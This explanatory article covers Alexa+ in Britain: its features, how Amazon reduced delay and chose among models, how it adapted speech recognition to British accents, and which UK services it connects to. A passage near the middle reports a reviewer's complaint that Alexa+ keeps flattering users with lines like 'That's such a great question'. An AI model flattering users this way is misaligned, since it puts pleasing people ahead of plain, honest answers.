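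| Making several calls for one request | Booking a table through OpenTable and adding it to the calendar | Since launch |
| Waiting for a condition | Turning down the thermostat when it is over 30°C outside | Since launch |
| Grounding an answer in a document | Finding the start of term in a school timetable | Since launch |
| Searching camera footage | "Did you see any black cats?" | Promised at launch, now being added gradually |
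| Reporting that something has not happened | The Daisy request | Not confirmed |
| Using websites without an API | Arranging an oven repair | Not announced |

British customers can already give Alexa+ some instructions that resemble the Daisy request. They can ask it to buy a product when the price drops, or to remind a particular family member to let the dog out when an Echo Show recognises them. In both cases Alexa+ waits for something to happen and does not have to search video for something that is missing.

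In March 2026, Amazon said only that British users would "soon" be able to ask about footage from their Ring cameras. It now has UK help pages for two camera features, both with a note that new features will reach compatible devices gradually during Early Access. Amazon's *Use Camera Event Summaries with Alexa+* covers questions such as "What happened around my house today?". The summaries can include people, parcels, movement and the doorbell. They require a Ring subscription, according to Amazon's *Set Up Smart Home Camera Features with Alexa+*.

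The second feature, AI Video Search, comes closer to what Rupanagudi needed because it can also find animals. According to Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*, it requires a Ring AI Pro subscription and a compatible Echo Show or Fire TV device to show the video.

Both features answer questions about events the camera has already recorded. None of these help pages describes asking Alexa+ to check the footage every day and warn the user if something is missing. A dog owner in Britain with the right subscription and screen could ask at noon to see any footage of the dog from that morning, but would have to remember to ask.

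## How Alexa+ stays fast and consistent

Rupanagudi wanted Alexa+ to confirm his request about Daisy within a couple of seconds, because a longer pause breaks up the conversation. The original Alexa had a similar limit. A chatbot on a screen can take longer because it can show its answer word by word or display a message that it is thinking. Someone who asks for the lights in a dark room can only wait, and Tran said customers expect the lights to come on "practically instantaneously".

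The rebuilt system was too slow for that at first. Once the team had the accuracy it wanted, Tran said, "everything was so slow". His account of how they sped it up, in Kazuya's transcript, covers the American service three months before the UK launch. The British service probably works the same way, since Amazon has announced no separate design for it. Tran did not say how much time each method saved, so the timings in the examples below are illustrative.

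### Starting before the request is complete

The engineers began with methods that programmers had used long before LLMs, such as making independent API calls at the same time. If a weather forecast takes 0.4 seconds to arrive and a calendar entry takes 0.3, fetching them together takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.7.

Alexa+ also starts work while the person is still speaking, which Tran called streaming. The words "let me know when" already suggest a reminder, so the system can begin choosing an expert before it receives the part about Daisy or noon. The user doesn't notice the work done during that time. But if the rest of the sentence calls for a different expert, Alexa+ has to choose again.

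Some preparation starts even earlier, as soon as the user says the wake word. While the user is still making the request, Alexa+ looks up which device picked up the word, the device's time zone and the account it belongs to. If those lookups take 0.3 seconds, the user waits 0.3 seconds less at the end of the request. Some of this work is unnecessary for some requests. For example, Alexa+ doesn't need the time zone to stop a song.

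Tran said the team "quickly exhausted" these methods. The methods shorten or hide the work around the LLM, but the LLM itself caused most of the delay.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

An LLM reads input tokens, which make up the prompt, and writes output tokens, which might form an API call or a spoken reply. Tran said that with the models Amazon was using, writing a token took more than ten times as long as reading one.

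The gap exists because an LLM receives the whole prompt at the start and can process many of its tokens at once, but has to write its output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it and requires another pass through the model.

Suppose a model takes 0.1 milliseconds to read a token and 10 milliseconds to write one. A simple request might then look like this:

| Step | Tokens | Time |
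|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 2,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| Writing the API call | 30 | 0.3 seconds |
| Writing out its reasoning first (optional) | 150 | 1.5 seconds |

Adding 150 tokens of reasoning, about a short paragraph, increases the request's total time from half a second to two seconds. If Alexa+ uses the LLM twice, once to choose the expert and once to write the API call, reasoning both times increases the wait from one second to four.

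Researchers call this written reasoning "chain of thought". It can improve accuracy, because a model that has just written down what the customer wants is more likely to choose the right action next. It also shows developers where a mistake began. Amazon's engineers therefore used it during development, but they turned it off in the live service. Tran compared leaving it on to running a program with its most detailed logging permanently on.

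He said the reasoning added "orders of magnitude" to the delay. That seems high if the model writes only a short paragraph of reasoning, which makes the request in the table four times slower. At the same speeds, 450 tokens of reasoning would make it ten times slower, and a model could easily write that much for a complicated request.

Turning off the reasoning probably made Alexa+ somewhat less accurate. The team's clearer APIs and less crowded prompts may have made up for this, but Tran did not compare the two effects.

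### Reusing and shortening the prompt

Reading is fast, but the prompts are long and much of their text is the same every time. Each prompt describes Alexa, the requests customers are likely to make and the experts available. With prompt caching, the system stores the results of processing the repeated text and reuses them for later requests. If 1,800 of the 2,000 tokens in the table were already cached, the model would have only 200 to read, and reading would take about 0.02 seconds instead of 0.2.

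Most model suppliers now offer prompt caching as standard, but they did not when Amazon began rebuilding Alexa. Amazon's engineers therefore developed a version with AWS and the suppliers.

Caching works only if the unchanging text comes first. A model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a change near the beginning makes everything stored after that point useless. If a prompt began with the current time instead of ending with it, Alexa+ would have to process the whole prompt again a minute later. The engineers therefore put the most stable text at the beginning and moved anything that changes towards the end.

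This can reduce accuracy because it puts Alexa's general rules at the beginning of the prompt, where the models gave instructions less weight. Tran said the team had to consider both effects when arranging the prompt, but he gave no rule for doing so.

The engineers also shortened the prompts, in part by replacing long identifiers. A lamp might have an identifier of 36 random characters so that no other device shares it, but the model only needs to tell it apart from the other lamps in the house. Alexa+ can call it "L1" in the prompt and put the real identifier back before making the API call. If the long identifier takes up 20 tokens and the short one two, the model saves about 0.2 seconds when writing an API call that includes it, but almost no time when reading the prompt.

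Short identifiers also help with caching. Real identifiers differ between households, so leaving them in the prompt could prevent Alexa+ from reusing its work on a request as common as "Alexa, stop". However, models divide text into tokens differently, so an abbreviation that saves tokens with one model may save none with another, or with the next version of the same model.

The team sometimes asked an LLM how to make the instructions clearer and shorter. Tran called this "instruction tuning", a term researchers normally use for a type of training.

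### Acting on a quick guess

Alexa+ can also use a technique called speculative execution, in which it sends the same request to two models at once. The smaller model answers sooner but makes more mistakes. Alexa+ starts acting on its answer while the larger model is still working, then compares the two answers. If they agree, it has a head start; otherwise, it discards the early work and follows the larger model.

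Suppose the small model takes 0.2 seconds, the large one takes 0.6, and the expert then takes 0.5 seconds to look something up. The result arrives after 1.1 seconds with the large model alone, or after 0.7 seconds if the small model guesses correctly. If the small model is right 80% of the time, the average wait is 0.78 seconds. A wrong guess adds no delay for the user, but Amazon pays to run two models for every request.

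Tran said the small model was right in many cases, but Alexa+ can act early only when a mistake would do no harm. For example, it can safely look up which speakers are in the living room. It should not switch on a light or start playing music until the larger model has confirmed the choice, because the user would notice a mistake even if Alexa+ reversed it a moment later. The method therefore helps more with gathering information than with the final action.

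According to Tran, the most effective step "by far" was to use the LLM fewer times per request. This was the main reason for combining small APIs into larger ones. In the example in the table, each use of the LLM takes half a second, so cutting three uses to one would save a second, far more than caching the prompt would. The engineers also made general models from outside suppliers run faster by fine-tuning them for the requests Alexa customers tend to make.

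### Consistent actions and varied replies

An LLM chooses each token according to probabilities, so the same request can lead to different replies, or even different actions. Developers can make a model always pick the most likely token, but its conversation then tends to be repetitive.

As Amazon tuned Alexa+ for accuracy and speed, the assistant became more efficient but also, in Tran's words, "more and more robotic". The team had to loosen some of its controls to bring back the personality.

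Some requests allow more varied responses than others. "Turn on the lights" should have the same result every time, and Tran said that playing the right music on the right speaker "most of the time" was not acceptable. "I'm bored" has no single right answer, so Alexa+ might reply "Hi, bored. I'm Alexa," offer to play music, or return to an earlier conversation about holiday destinations.

The prompt helps Alexa+ treat these requests differently. For a bored user, it can include notes on past conversations. Tran said the team worked out what to include through repeated trials and used summaries to keep the prompts short. For safety, the team supplemented the model's instructions with separate checks on its input and output text.

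Writers directly controlled the original Alexa's personality. *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, an article from the industry group Association for Advancing Automation, uses marriage proposals as an example. Amazon said in 2017 that more than a million people had asked Alexa to marry them. Its staff had written the refusals in advance, and comedy writers supplied the jokes. Rausch said in the article that the company now influences Alexa's replies through training data and further training.

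The article's author also proposed to Alexa+, which declined, saying it was more of a "helpful digital companion" and would probably short-circuit during the vows. A model can write a new joke each time without causing trouble, as long as it always declines the proposal.

A conversation with Alexa+ may involve more than one model, which makes it harder to keep the assistant's personality consistent. Amazon said in February 2025 that it adjusted every model in the system to reflect Alexa's personality.

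### Choosing among more than 70 models

Choosing an expert settles which tools Alexa+ will use, but the system also has to choose a model. Amazon gets many of its models, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, through Bedrock, its cloud service for using models from several companies. In its February 2025 announcement, Amazon said it matched each request with the model that offered the best balance of accuracy and speed.

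In *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, which appeared after the UK launch, Rausch said Alexa+ uses more than 70 models. He said Amazon trained them differently and used them for different tasks and parts of the system. Tran said Amazon also trains many smaller models that are not LLMs, and Rausch's total probably includes them.

Amazon wants smaller models for simple commands such as "Alexa, stop". An LLM could handle that command, but Tran called using one overkill. A small model that recognises a few common commands can respond faster and at lower cost, and it cannot generate an unexpected reply.

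Amazon decided early on to use several models, partly because no model available at the time was good enough at everything. The engineers first saw this as a convenience for development, since they could replace a model when a better one came out, but then found they could keep the arrangement in the live service. Bedrock lets them change the model behind a feature while the service is running, so an Echo's answers could improve or get worse without a device update.

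Choosing which model to use is difficult. Sending every request to all the suitable models and taking the fastest, cheapest or most accurate answer might reduce the delay, but it would use far more computing power. Tran said only that the team used "a combination of techniques". Neither he nor Rausch said which requests go to Nova and which to Claude.

### What the newest Echo chips do

Amazon designs two chips for its newest Echo devices. The AZ3 is in the Echo Dot Max, and the more advanced AZ3 Pro is in the Echo Studio, Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11. In October 2026, Amazon also put the AZ3 in the standard Echo Dot. Amazon (2026) said the chip's AI Accelerator, a part built to run AI models, filters out background noise and makes the device better at detecting conversation.

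Before the LLM does anything, the device has to pick up the wake word over a television or a running tap and work out whether people are talking to Alexa+ or to each other. AWS says the device's chips also do some visual processing.

Amazon's own chips process audio on the device, but the Nova and Claude models that Alexa+ uses through Bedrock run in Amazon's data centres. In the Quartz article *Amazon is designing its own AI chips for Echo and Fire TV*, Tolomia (2026) wrote that the chips process AI workloads locally rather than sending them to remote servers, which is true of the audio work but not of these models. When Amazon introduced the chips, it described the accelerator as designed for "AI edge models of the future", meaning models that run on the device.

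Owners of older devices can therefore use the same large models as people with a new Echo. That would explain why Alexa+ works on so much old hardware.

Older devices lack the improved listening. Amazon first said the AZ3 improved wake word detection by "over 50%", while Amazon (2026) put the gain at "nearly 50%" in its announcement for India. Amazon did not explain what it measured for either figure. The gain does not depend on Alexa+, since Amazon began selling the Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio in India in May 2026, when customers there still had only the original Alexa.

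It is less clear how much a new chip shortens the wait for an answer. A reviewer for the technology site Notebookcheck found that even simple commands took noticeably longer with Alexa+ on older devices, and reported that Amazon recommended the newest generation to fix this. Some readers with new devices agreed that they were faster. A better chip might, for example, detect sooner that the user has finished speaking, but it cannot make a model in a data centre generate its answer any faster.

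### The reasoning update for Fire TV

On 30 September 2026, Amazon announced better reasoning for Alexa+ on Fire TV. In *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*, Rao (2026) gave examples of what viewers would be able to ask for, including the Marvel films in the order their stories take place and shows that "were nominated for the recent Emmys but got snubbed".

To answer the Emmys request, Alexa+ has to find the nominees, remove the winners and check which of the remaining shows the viewer can watch, which keyword matching alone could not do. Streaming Better's *Fire TV is Getting a Dedicated Alexa+ Hub for 'Smarter' Recommendations* (2026) reported that Alexa+ would draw on the customer's subscriptions and viewing history, what is available to watch, and general knowledge. Viewers would also be able to ask follow-up questions.

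Amazon has not said that the Fire TV models will write out their reasoning before they answer, so the improvement may not conflict with the decision to turn off written reasoning. It could come from better models or from the additional information in the prompt, which takes much less time to read than reasoning takes to write.

If Amazon does allow some written reasoning, a film search is a sensible place for it. People choosing something to watch can tolerate a longer wait than people turning on a light, and a television can show that the search is under way. Alexa+ already uses different models for different tasks, so Amazon could use a slower one for difficult searches and keep a fast one for the lights.

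British users did not have the update as of early December 2026. Amazon planned to begin the release in the US in November, on the Fire TV Stick 4K Max, the Fire TV Cube and televisions with Fire TV built in. Streaming Better reported that more countries would follow in early 2027 but did not say whether the UK would be among them.

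## How Alexa+ was adapted to British accents and speech

A quick reply is useful only if Alexa+ has heard the request correctly. When someone in Glasgow says "I'm knackered and it's nippy in here", the speech recogniser has to identify the words despite the Scottish accent. An LLM then has to work out that the speaker is tired and cold, and might like the heating on. Finally, Alexa+ has to answer without irritating the speaker.

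Recognising British accents, understanding British vocabulary and sounding natural are separate problems. An LLM can learn what "knackered" means from written text, but that won't help if the speech recogniser transcribes the word as "lacquered". A correct answer can still sound false if the assistant calls the user "mate".

### The Cambridge team

Amazon's Tech Hub in Cambridge led much of the British work. In its launch statement, Amazon said engineers, designers and speech scientists there had fine-tuned the models and invented new techniques for understanding speech. It mentioned Geordie, Scouse and the accents of the Scottish Highlands and Welsh valleys, and said its teams were "committed to getting it right".

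Amazon's language experts in Cambridge were already training the original Alexa on British pronunciation in 2020, including the rolled Scottish R and the long vowels of southern England. That September, the company also worked with Susie Dent, a lexicographer on the TV quiz Countdown, to add hundreds of regional words, according to LBC's *Countdown's Susie Dent helps Amazon's Alexa understand more UK regional dialects* (2020).

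Most of the examples Amazon gave at the time were questions about language, such as "Alexa, what are regional words for woodlice?" These are easier to handle than requests that contain dialect words, because the question itself is in standard English. In a survey Amazon commissioned, 34% of 2,000 Britons said they struggled to understand dialects, and more than half admitted to nodding along when they were lost. Amazon's engineers worked on having Alexa ask a follow-up question when it didn't understand.

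### Reinforcement learning

Amazon says the Cambridge team used reinforcement learning, accent-neutral speech representations and regional embeddings for Alexa+, according to MacTrast's *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Available in the UK At No Additional Cost*. Amazon has published little about how Alexa+ applies these techniques. The research papers described here illustrate the general methods, and Amazon's versions may differ.

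Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, a 2025 Amazon paper by Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues, applies it to a speech recogniser built around an LLM. The model writes several transcripts of the same recording, and the training program compares each one with a human transcript. Transcripts score higher when they have a lower word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

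The program scores each transcript relative to the others in its group. Suppose the model transcribes a ten-word request four times, making zero, one, one and four errors. The average is 1.5 errors. After the program adjusts for how widely the scores vary, the error-free transcript gets +1, the two with one error get about +0.33 each, and the worst gets about −1.67. Training then makes the better transcripts more likely and the worst one less likely.

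The gains were largest on difficult recordings. When Shivakumar and colleagues tested their smaller model on meetings recorded with one distant microphone, a kind of recording it had not trained on, its error rate fell from 87.9% to 37.6%. Most of the improvement came from the model adding fewer words that nobody had said, down from 56.7 to 7.4 for every 100 words spoken. On clearer English recordings, the error rate hardly changed and sometimes rose slightly. Speech picked up by an Echo across a noisy kitchen is more like the meeting recordings, but the paper has no separate results for British accents.

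Word error rate treats every word as equally important. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) addresses this with an extra reward for getting keywords right and a fixed penalty for invented text. For a voice assistant, the keywords might be the name of a song or the length of a timer, where a mistake does much more harm than mishearing "please".

### Accent-neutral representations and regional embeddings

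A speech recogniser converts sound into a representation, a set of numbers that describes the speech, before it chooses words. In an accent-neutral representation, the numbers for "bath" would be much the same whether the speaker came from Leeds or London, so the rest of the system would not have to learn the word separately for each accent.

One way to do this is adversarial training. A second model tries to predict the speaker's accent from the representation alone. Engineers train the recogniser to get the words right while making the accent harder to predict, so it gradually discards information that reveals the accent.

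In 2019, Amazon tried adversarial training on the words of a request rather than the sound. At the time, it trained a new model from scratch for each of British, American and Indian English. Amazon Science's *Adapting Alexa to regional language variations* describes an alternative, a program that sorted requests by topic, such as music or weather. One part learned what English has in common everywhere, and others specialised in the US, the UK, India and Canada. The program also learned how much weight to give each country's part. A restaurant request might depend almost entirely on one country's part, because restaurants in Mumbai and London have different names.

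Combining the parts improved accuracy by 18% to 116% over models that Amazon trained on each country's English alone. Adversarial training, which forced the shared part to ignore regional differences, generally made the program worse. Only the UK data showed a slight improvement, which the researchers could not yet explain.

A regional embedding gives the model information about the speaker's accent, which can settle ambiguities that an accent-neutral representation cannot. For example, "luck" in some northern English accents sounds much like "look" in a southern one, so a recogniser given the speaker's region is more likely to choose the right word.

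In a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, Falai adapted models designed to verify who is speaking to create embeddings for six dialects of the British Isles. Falai used the embeddings to generate speech in those dialects, but a speech recogniser could use the same kind of information to interpret dialect speech.

Amazon researchers have also tried adding a small set of extra layers, called an adapter, for each accent. Bhatia, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Don't stop self-supervision*, tested this on four accents and reduced word errors by an average of 22.7%. A reduction of that size would lower a 20% word error rate to about 15.5%. Retraining the whole speech encoder for each accent reduced errors only slightly more, by 25.1%. Adapters are therefore an efficient way to support many accents, as long as the system can select the right one. The paper was mainly about non-native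 speakers, so the gain for a Scouse accent could be quite different.

Amazon removes accent information and then adds it back in, so Alexa+ could use the neutral representation for most words and the embedding for words that differ between regions. The 2019 program similarly paired a shared part with regional ones.

### How well recognisers cope with British accents

TechRadar's *'Tough night for Chelsea, mate'* reports Amazon's claim that Alexa+ will have no trouble even with strong regional accents, because the company trained it on large amounts of speech from around the UK. Neither Amazon nor any independent tester appears to have published accuracy figures for Alexa+ by accent. The best recent evidence on accuracy by accent comes from other speech recognisers.

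The bank NatWest tested 11 set-ups for a voice assistant that would answer questions about customers' spending. For *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) recorded 90 people reading from a pool of 200 questions and kept 2,919 recordings. They tested the set-ups on each recording, both clean and with simulated problems such as background noise, echo and other people talking. The table gives the word error rates for six of the set-ups, averaged over all those conditions.

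| Recogniser | Scottish | Southern English | Other British | Non-British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 11.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second chunks | 22.2% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Cohere | 14.8% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Whisper Turbo | 16.1% | 18.2% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Nemotron, before fine-tuning | 17.4% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| Nemotron, after fine-tuning | 15.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.6% |

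In eight of the 11 set-ups, the speech recogniser made fewer errors with Scottish speakers than with speakers from southern England. The clearest exception was Qwen3-ASR, whose error rate for Scottish speech nearly doubled when it processed the audio in one-second chunks instead of all at once. In the other ten set-ups, error rates for the best and worst groups differed by at most 3.3 percentage points.

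The Qwen result is relevant to Alexa+, which also starts work before the speaker has finished. Tests on complete recordings might therefore miss an accent problem that appears only in live use.

Noise usually made more difference than accent. Across the set-ups, the average error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings, 20.0% when other people were talking and 28.6% in the hardest condition, which combined several kinds of distortion.

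Haq and colleagues also passed the transcripts to an LLM to turn into calls to the bank's software. Recognisers with more word errors generally led to more wrong calls, but errors in a few important words caused many of them. The recognisers got the name of one common British retailer right only 56.3% of the time. One transcribed "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" as "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The LLM took no action on that request, so the customer would at least know to try again.

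Some errors were harder to notice. A recogniser sometimes transcribed "sixty" days as "sixteen" or "six", and the LLM then calculated the customer's spending over the wrong period without expressing any uncertainty. A similar error in Alexa+ would set a timer for 16 minutes instead of 60. If Alexa+ read the duration back, a user who was listening could catch the mistake.

NatWest's fine-tuning on British speech reduced the average error rate of Nemotron, Nvidia's real-time transcription model, from 18.2% to 16.1%. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst accent groups from 2.3 percentage points to 1.5. The error rate fell most for the "Other British" group, by three points. Amazon could probably get similar benefits from training on regional speech, but their size would depend on how accurate Alexa+ was before the training.

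The NatWest study does not show whether Amazon's claim is true. It did not include Alexa+, and people often speak more carefully when they read aloud. The "Other British" group had only about 20 speakers, including some with Northern Irish, Welsh, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands accents. Haq and colleagues do not list Geordie or Scouse, two of the accents Amazon named at the launch.

A smaller piece of evidence suggests that Scottish accents can still cause difficulty. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper large-v3, on speech from the north-east and south-east of Scotland. Whisper made more errors on this speech than on a standard set of recordings, where its error rate was 3.64%. Part of the difference may come from how people transcribed the speech, and the standard recordings may have been in Whisper's training data. Even so, "Scottish"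 covers several accents, and a good average across them may hide poor results for speakers in one place, such as Aberdeen.

### Public worry about accents

In February 2026, the University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects* cited an unnamed survey in which 52% of UK residents were concerned that AI might struggle with accents or dialects. The figure was 57% in Wales, 67% in Northern Ireland and 71% in Scotland.

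The 52% figure comes from a survey by ICS.AI, a Basingstoke company that sells conversational AI to local councils and other public bodies. *ICS.AI commissions landmark UK dialects study with the University of Sheffield* (2026) gives the same figures and links to the company's National AI Survey. ICS.AI also commissioned the Sheffield research. Sim, in *How Do Citizens Feel About AI in Public Services?*, confirms the source of the 52% and reports it as a concern about AI-led public services, so the respondents were thinking about something closer to a council phone line than a home speaker.

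ICS.AI has described the 2,000 people in the sample inconsistently. *AI-Curious or AI-Native?*, the company's page on the results, calls them "UK employees", which would exclude most pensioners. *The State of AI in Britain 2026* (2026), its page on a second survey in June, calls the same people UK adults and dates the first survey to January, two months before Alexa+ arrived.

The regional figures also have wide margins of error. If the sample matched the UK population, it included about 160 people in Scotland and 55 in Northern Ireland, so the margins are roughly 7 and 12 percentage points. The figures still show that Scots were more worried than the UK as a whole, but not that they were more worried than people in Northern Ireland.

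This shows that Amazon needs to persuade people in Scotland that Alexa+ will understand them, but it doesn't measure how often AI misunderstands anyone. The NatWest results suggest that the fear there may be greater than the problem, at least with some recognisers. Chris Montgomery, the dialect specialist who leads the Sheffield study, told Government Transformation's *New research tackles accent bias in public service AI* that he wants councils to ask whether a system has "been tested by the people that we serve". Amazon could answer that question about Alexa+ by publishing its error rates for each region.

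### British words and customs

After recognising the words, Alexa+ has to interpret them as a British speaker would. Amazon's main example is "cheers", which can mean thank you, goodbye or a toast, so Alexa+ has to rely on context. After it sets a timer, "cheers" probably means thanks and needs no further action. Amazon also says Alexa+ understands "cuppa", "knackered" and "it's nippy", which means it's chilly outside.

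An LLM has an advantage here over the original Alexa. British books, newspapers and websites are full of such words, so a model trained on a wide range of text can probably interpret most of them. Amazon's engineers still have to make sure it uses the British meaning when British and American English differ. MacTrast gives the example of "entrée", which means a main course in the US but a starter in the UK. Someone in the UK who asks for an entrée recipe could otherwise get one for a main course.

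Amazon also changed how Alexa+ says dates, so it says "the 15th of March" instead of "March 15th". This is mostly a matter of style in speech, where both versions are clear, but written dates can be misread. When a British school emails parents about a trip on 3/4, it means 3 April, but an assistant that follows the American order would add the trip to the calendar for 4 March.

Alexa+ also needs to recognise references to British life. Expert Reviews' *Alexa+ arrives in the UK, and she's proper tuned* (2026) reported that it recognises pickled onion Monster Munch, a brand of crisps. That is a good sign for shopping lists, but a well-known brand is easier to recognise than the name of a village or a local takeaway.

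### The London demonstrations

Amazon showed journalists the British version in London just before the launch. Trevor Wood, a lead scientist for Alexa who works in Cambridge, asked about the previous night's football. Alexa+ had a record of the team he supports and replied, "Fantastic news mate, Arsenal absolutely smashed Leverkusen 2-0". Wood then asked on behalf of a friend who supports Chelsea. Alexa+ sounded sad as it said, "Tough night for Chelsea, mate," and explained that Paris Saint-Germain had won 3-0 and knocked them out of the Champions League.

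To answer, Alexa+ had to find the latest results, connect each man with his club and choose a suitable tone. But Amazon chose the requests, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well Alexa+ handles accents or how reliable it is in everyday use. Expert Reviews pointed out that the demonstrations it saw were scripted to show Alexa+ at its best.

Reactions to the new personality were mixed. TechRadar's reporter was impressed that people no longer had to phrase commands in a particular way, but found the football talk slightly strange in Alexa's "middle-class female voice". In Stuff's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in the UK*, Spencer Hart compared the assistant to an awkward man in a pub who tries too hard to fit in. He heard it call someone "mate" and was fairly sure it also said "blimey", which he found endearing.

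The praise annoyed Hart more. Alexa+ kept saying things like "That's such a great question" and "I'm so glad you asked", which reminded him of an American customer service script. He found this patronising and said he would prefer a more robotic answer that got to the point. Amazon had taught Alexa+ some British slang without removing a habit that made it sound American. According to MacRumors, Amazon said the assistant might also say "you're taking the mickey" or "Bob's your uncle". More phrases like these would not address Hart's complaint, and might make the contrast between the British slang and the American-sounding praise worse.

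This is one journalist's opinion, and other people may enjoy the compliments. Amazon's underlying problem is choosing a default manner for millions of people with different tastes. An Arsenal fan might enjoy a joke about a football result at breakfast but find it annoying when they only want the score.

### Voices, and what Amazon has changed

British users could not choose a different regional accent for Alexa+ at launch, according to TechRadar. Someone with a strong Geordie accent could speak naturally but would therefore not hear a Geordie reply.

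Regional voices are still difficult to make convincingly. In *Segmental Evaluation of Accent and Pronunciation for Speech Generation*, Ross and Zhong (2026) say that synthetic speech can still be distinguished from a real person's in accents other than mainstream American and standard southern British English, contrary to a common claim. They also found that automatic measures of quality do not match what listeners hear, so a company could give a regional voice a good score that local people would dispute.

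A synthetic voice can carry traces of another accent. An assistant could call someone "mate" and then say "water" with an American T, which would sound out of place in Britain. When researchers changed the pronunciation of "latter" to a British form, the speech model sometimes produced a version closer to the American one, because the numbers describing the speaker's voice also influenced its accent. *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis* (2026) introduces a way to measure how often this happens.

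Amazon responded to complaints about Alexa+'s voices before the British launch. In TechRadar's *Alexa+ is 'just more delightful,' says Amazon's VP of Alexa and Echo*, Daniel Rausch said a minority of customers disliked the new voices. Amazon therefore began offering a wider range, and Alexa+ now invites people to change its settings when it introduces itself. Users can also report a fault by telling Alexa+ about it.

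Changing the voice does not stop Alexa+ from praising users' questions. As of early December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have announced a specific fix for this in the UK, or a choice of British regional accents.

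## The British services, news and radio that Alexa+ connects to

Alexa+ can book a haircut only if a company that works with local salons has connected its booking system. Ordering a takeaway or booking a plumber or holiday also depends on companies connecting their systems. When Amazon launched the service in March 2026, many of the British companies it named were not ready.

### What worked at launch, and what Amazon promised

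In its launch statement, Amazon listed restaurant bookings through OpenTable, home control through Philips and the British heating brand Hive, and music from Amazon Music, Spotify and Apple Music. It also named five news providers and said Alexa+ could play more than 1,000 radio stations. Amazon said seven more companies would follow "soon". The table shows the status of these services as of early December 2026. "Not confirmed" means there is no clear evidence that a service has started in the UK, though it may have.

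| Service | What it is for | UK status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTable | Restaurant tables | Available since launch |
| Hive, Philips | Heating and lighting | Available since launch |
| Amazon Music, Spotify, Apple Music | Music | Available since launch |
| Just Eat | Takeaways and groceries | Not confirmed |
| Treatwell | Hair and beauty appointments | Not confirmed |
| Fresha | Hair and beauty appointments | Not confirmed |
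| Checkatrade | Tradespeople | Not confirmed |
| Bark | Tradespeople and other local professionals | Not confirmed |
| SevenRooms | Restaurant tables | Not confirmed |
| Access Hospitality | Restaurant and pub bookings | Not confirmed |
| Ring camera search | Finding parcels, visitors or animals in footage | Being added gradually |

Just Eat gave the most detail. In its announcement, *DID SOMEBODY SAY…. "Alexa, what's for dinner"?*, the company said customers would be able to order from its 100,000 partner brands, including for midweek groceries, or repeat their usual order from a favourite restaurant. It said it would work with Amazon "in 2026" to bring this to customers, without clearly promising a launch by the end of the year. Neither company appears to have announced a launch since.

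Fresha's own post about Alexa+ also used the future tense. By September, Fresha had connected its marketplace of 140,000 businesses to ChatGPT and Claude, according to CX Network's *Fresha goes conversational with native Claude and ChatGPT integration for beauty bookings*. Those assistants find an appointment and then send the customer to Fresha to confirm and pay.

Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* (2026) require, as their first principle, that customers finish the task with Alexa, without going to another website or app. A company therefore has to make its whole booking process work by voice, including on speakers with no screen. Amazon also opens its building tools only to selected partners who work directly with its staff. Both restrictions could explain why the British services have been slow to arrive, though neither Amazon nor the companies have given a reason.

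Amazon's help pages for British customers don't reliably show which services are available. The pages on ordering food and on booking haircuts and massages both say that features will arrive gradually during Early Access. Some examples are still American. The food page tells users they can ask "where is my Grubhub order", and Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+* suggests buying two tickets for the Seahawks, Seattle's American football team.

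### What Amazon has added since

On 23 July 2026, Amazon announced new tools for makers of smart home devices and named the first brands to use them. These brands include several that are common in British homes, such as Bosch, Eufy, Yale and TP-Link's Tapo. Many of their products already accepted basic Alexa commands. The new tools are meant to give Alexa access to the functions it could not reach before.

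Amazon also named a dozen companies that would start building services for Alexa+ later in the year, including Virgin Atlantic, the coach company FlixBus, the meditation app Headspace and the design tool Canva. Others on the list, such as Greyhound and the Florida railway Brightline, are of little use in the UK. The third part of the update was Amazon Wallet, which lets customers pay other companies with a card saved in their Amazon account.

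T3 covered this in *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026), but the headline was premature for British users. The companies had not yet built their services, and Amazon gave no UK dates for them.

Next, in October, the travel company eDreams ODIGEO announced that people would be able to find and book flights, hotels and hire cars by talking to Alexa+. In *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, Wilmot (2026) added package holidays and rail, and reported that the service would arrive "in the coming weeks", despite the "now" in the headline. eDreams ODIGEO did not name any countries or a start date in its announcement, so it is unclear whether British users have the service.

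Alexa+ sends the traveller's request to eDreams ODIGEO, which searches for trips and returns options for Alexa+ to present in the conversation. The company also handles the booking, the financial guarantees and customer support. It called voice search a new "acquisition channel" as it tries to reach 13 million subscribers by March 2030. Travellers may want to compare prices elsewhere, since these options come from one company that wants to sign them up.

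### Booking a table, step by step

OpenTable is the only booking service on Amazon's UK list that has clearly worked since launch. Amazon's help page for British customers, *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*, describes what happens when someone says "I'd like to book a dinner reservation for two people tonight".

1. Alexa+ asks about anything missing, such as the type of food, the time or the area.
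2. It recommends a few restaurants from the linked booking service. An Echo Show also displays their distance, type of food and ratings.
3. If the restaurant or time the user wants is not available, it suggests alternatives.
4. Before booking, it asks permission to share some of the user's profile details with the booking service.
5. The booking service sends a confirmation email, and Alexa+ adds the meal to the user's calendar.

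The permission in step 4 covers sharing personal details and is separate from agreeing to the booking. A user who says yes without listening carefully could miss a wrong time or date. The email is the best place to catch such a mistake because it comes from the company that holds the table and shows the details that company received.

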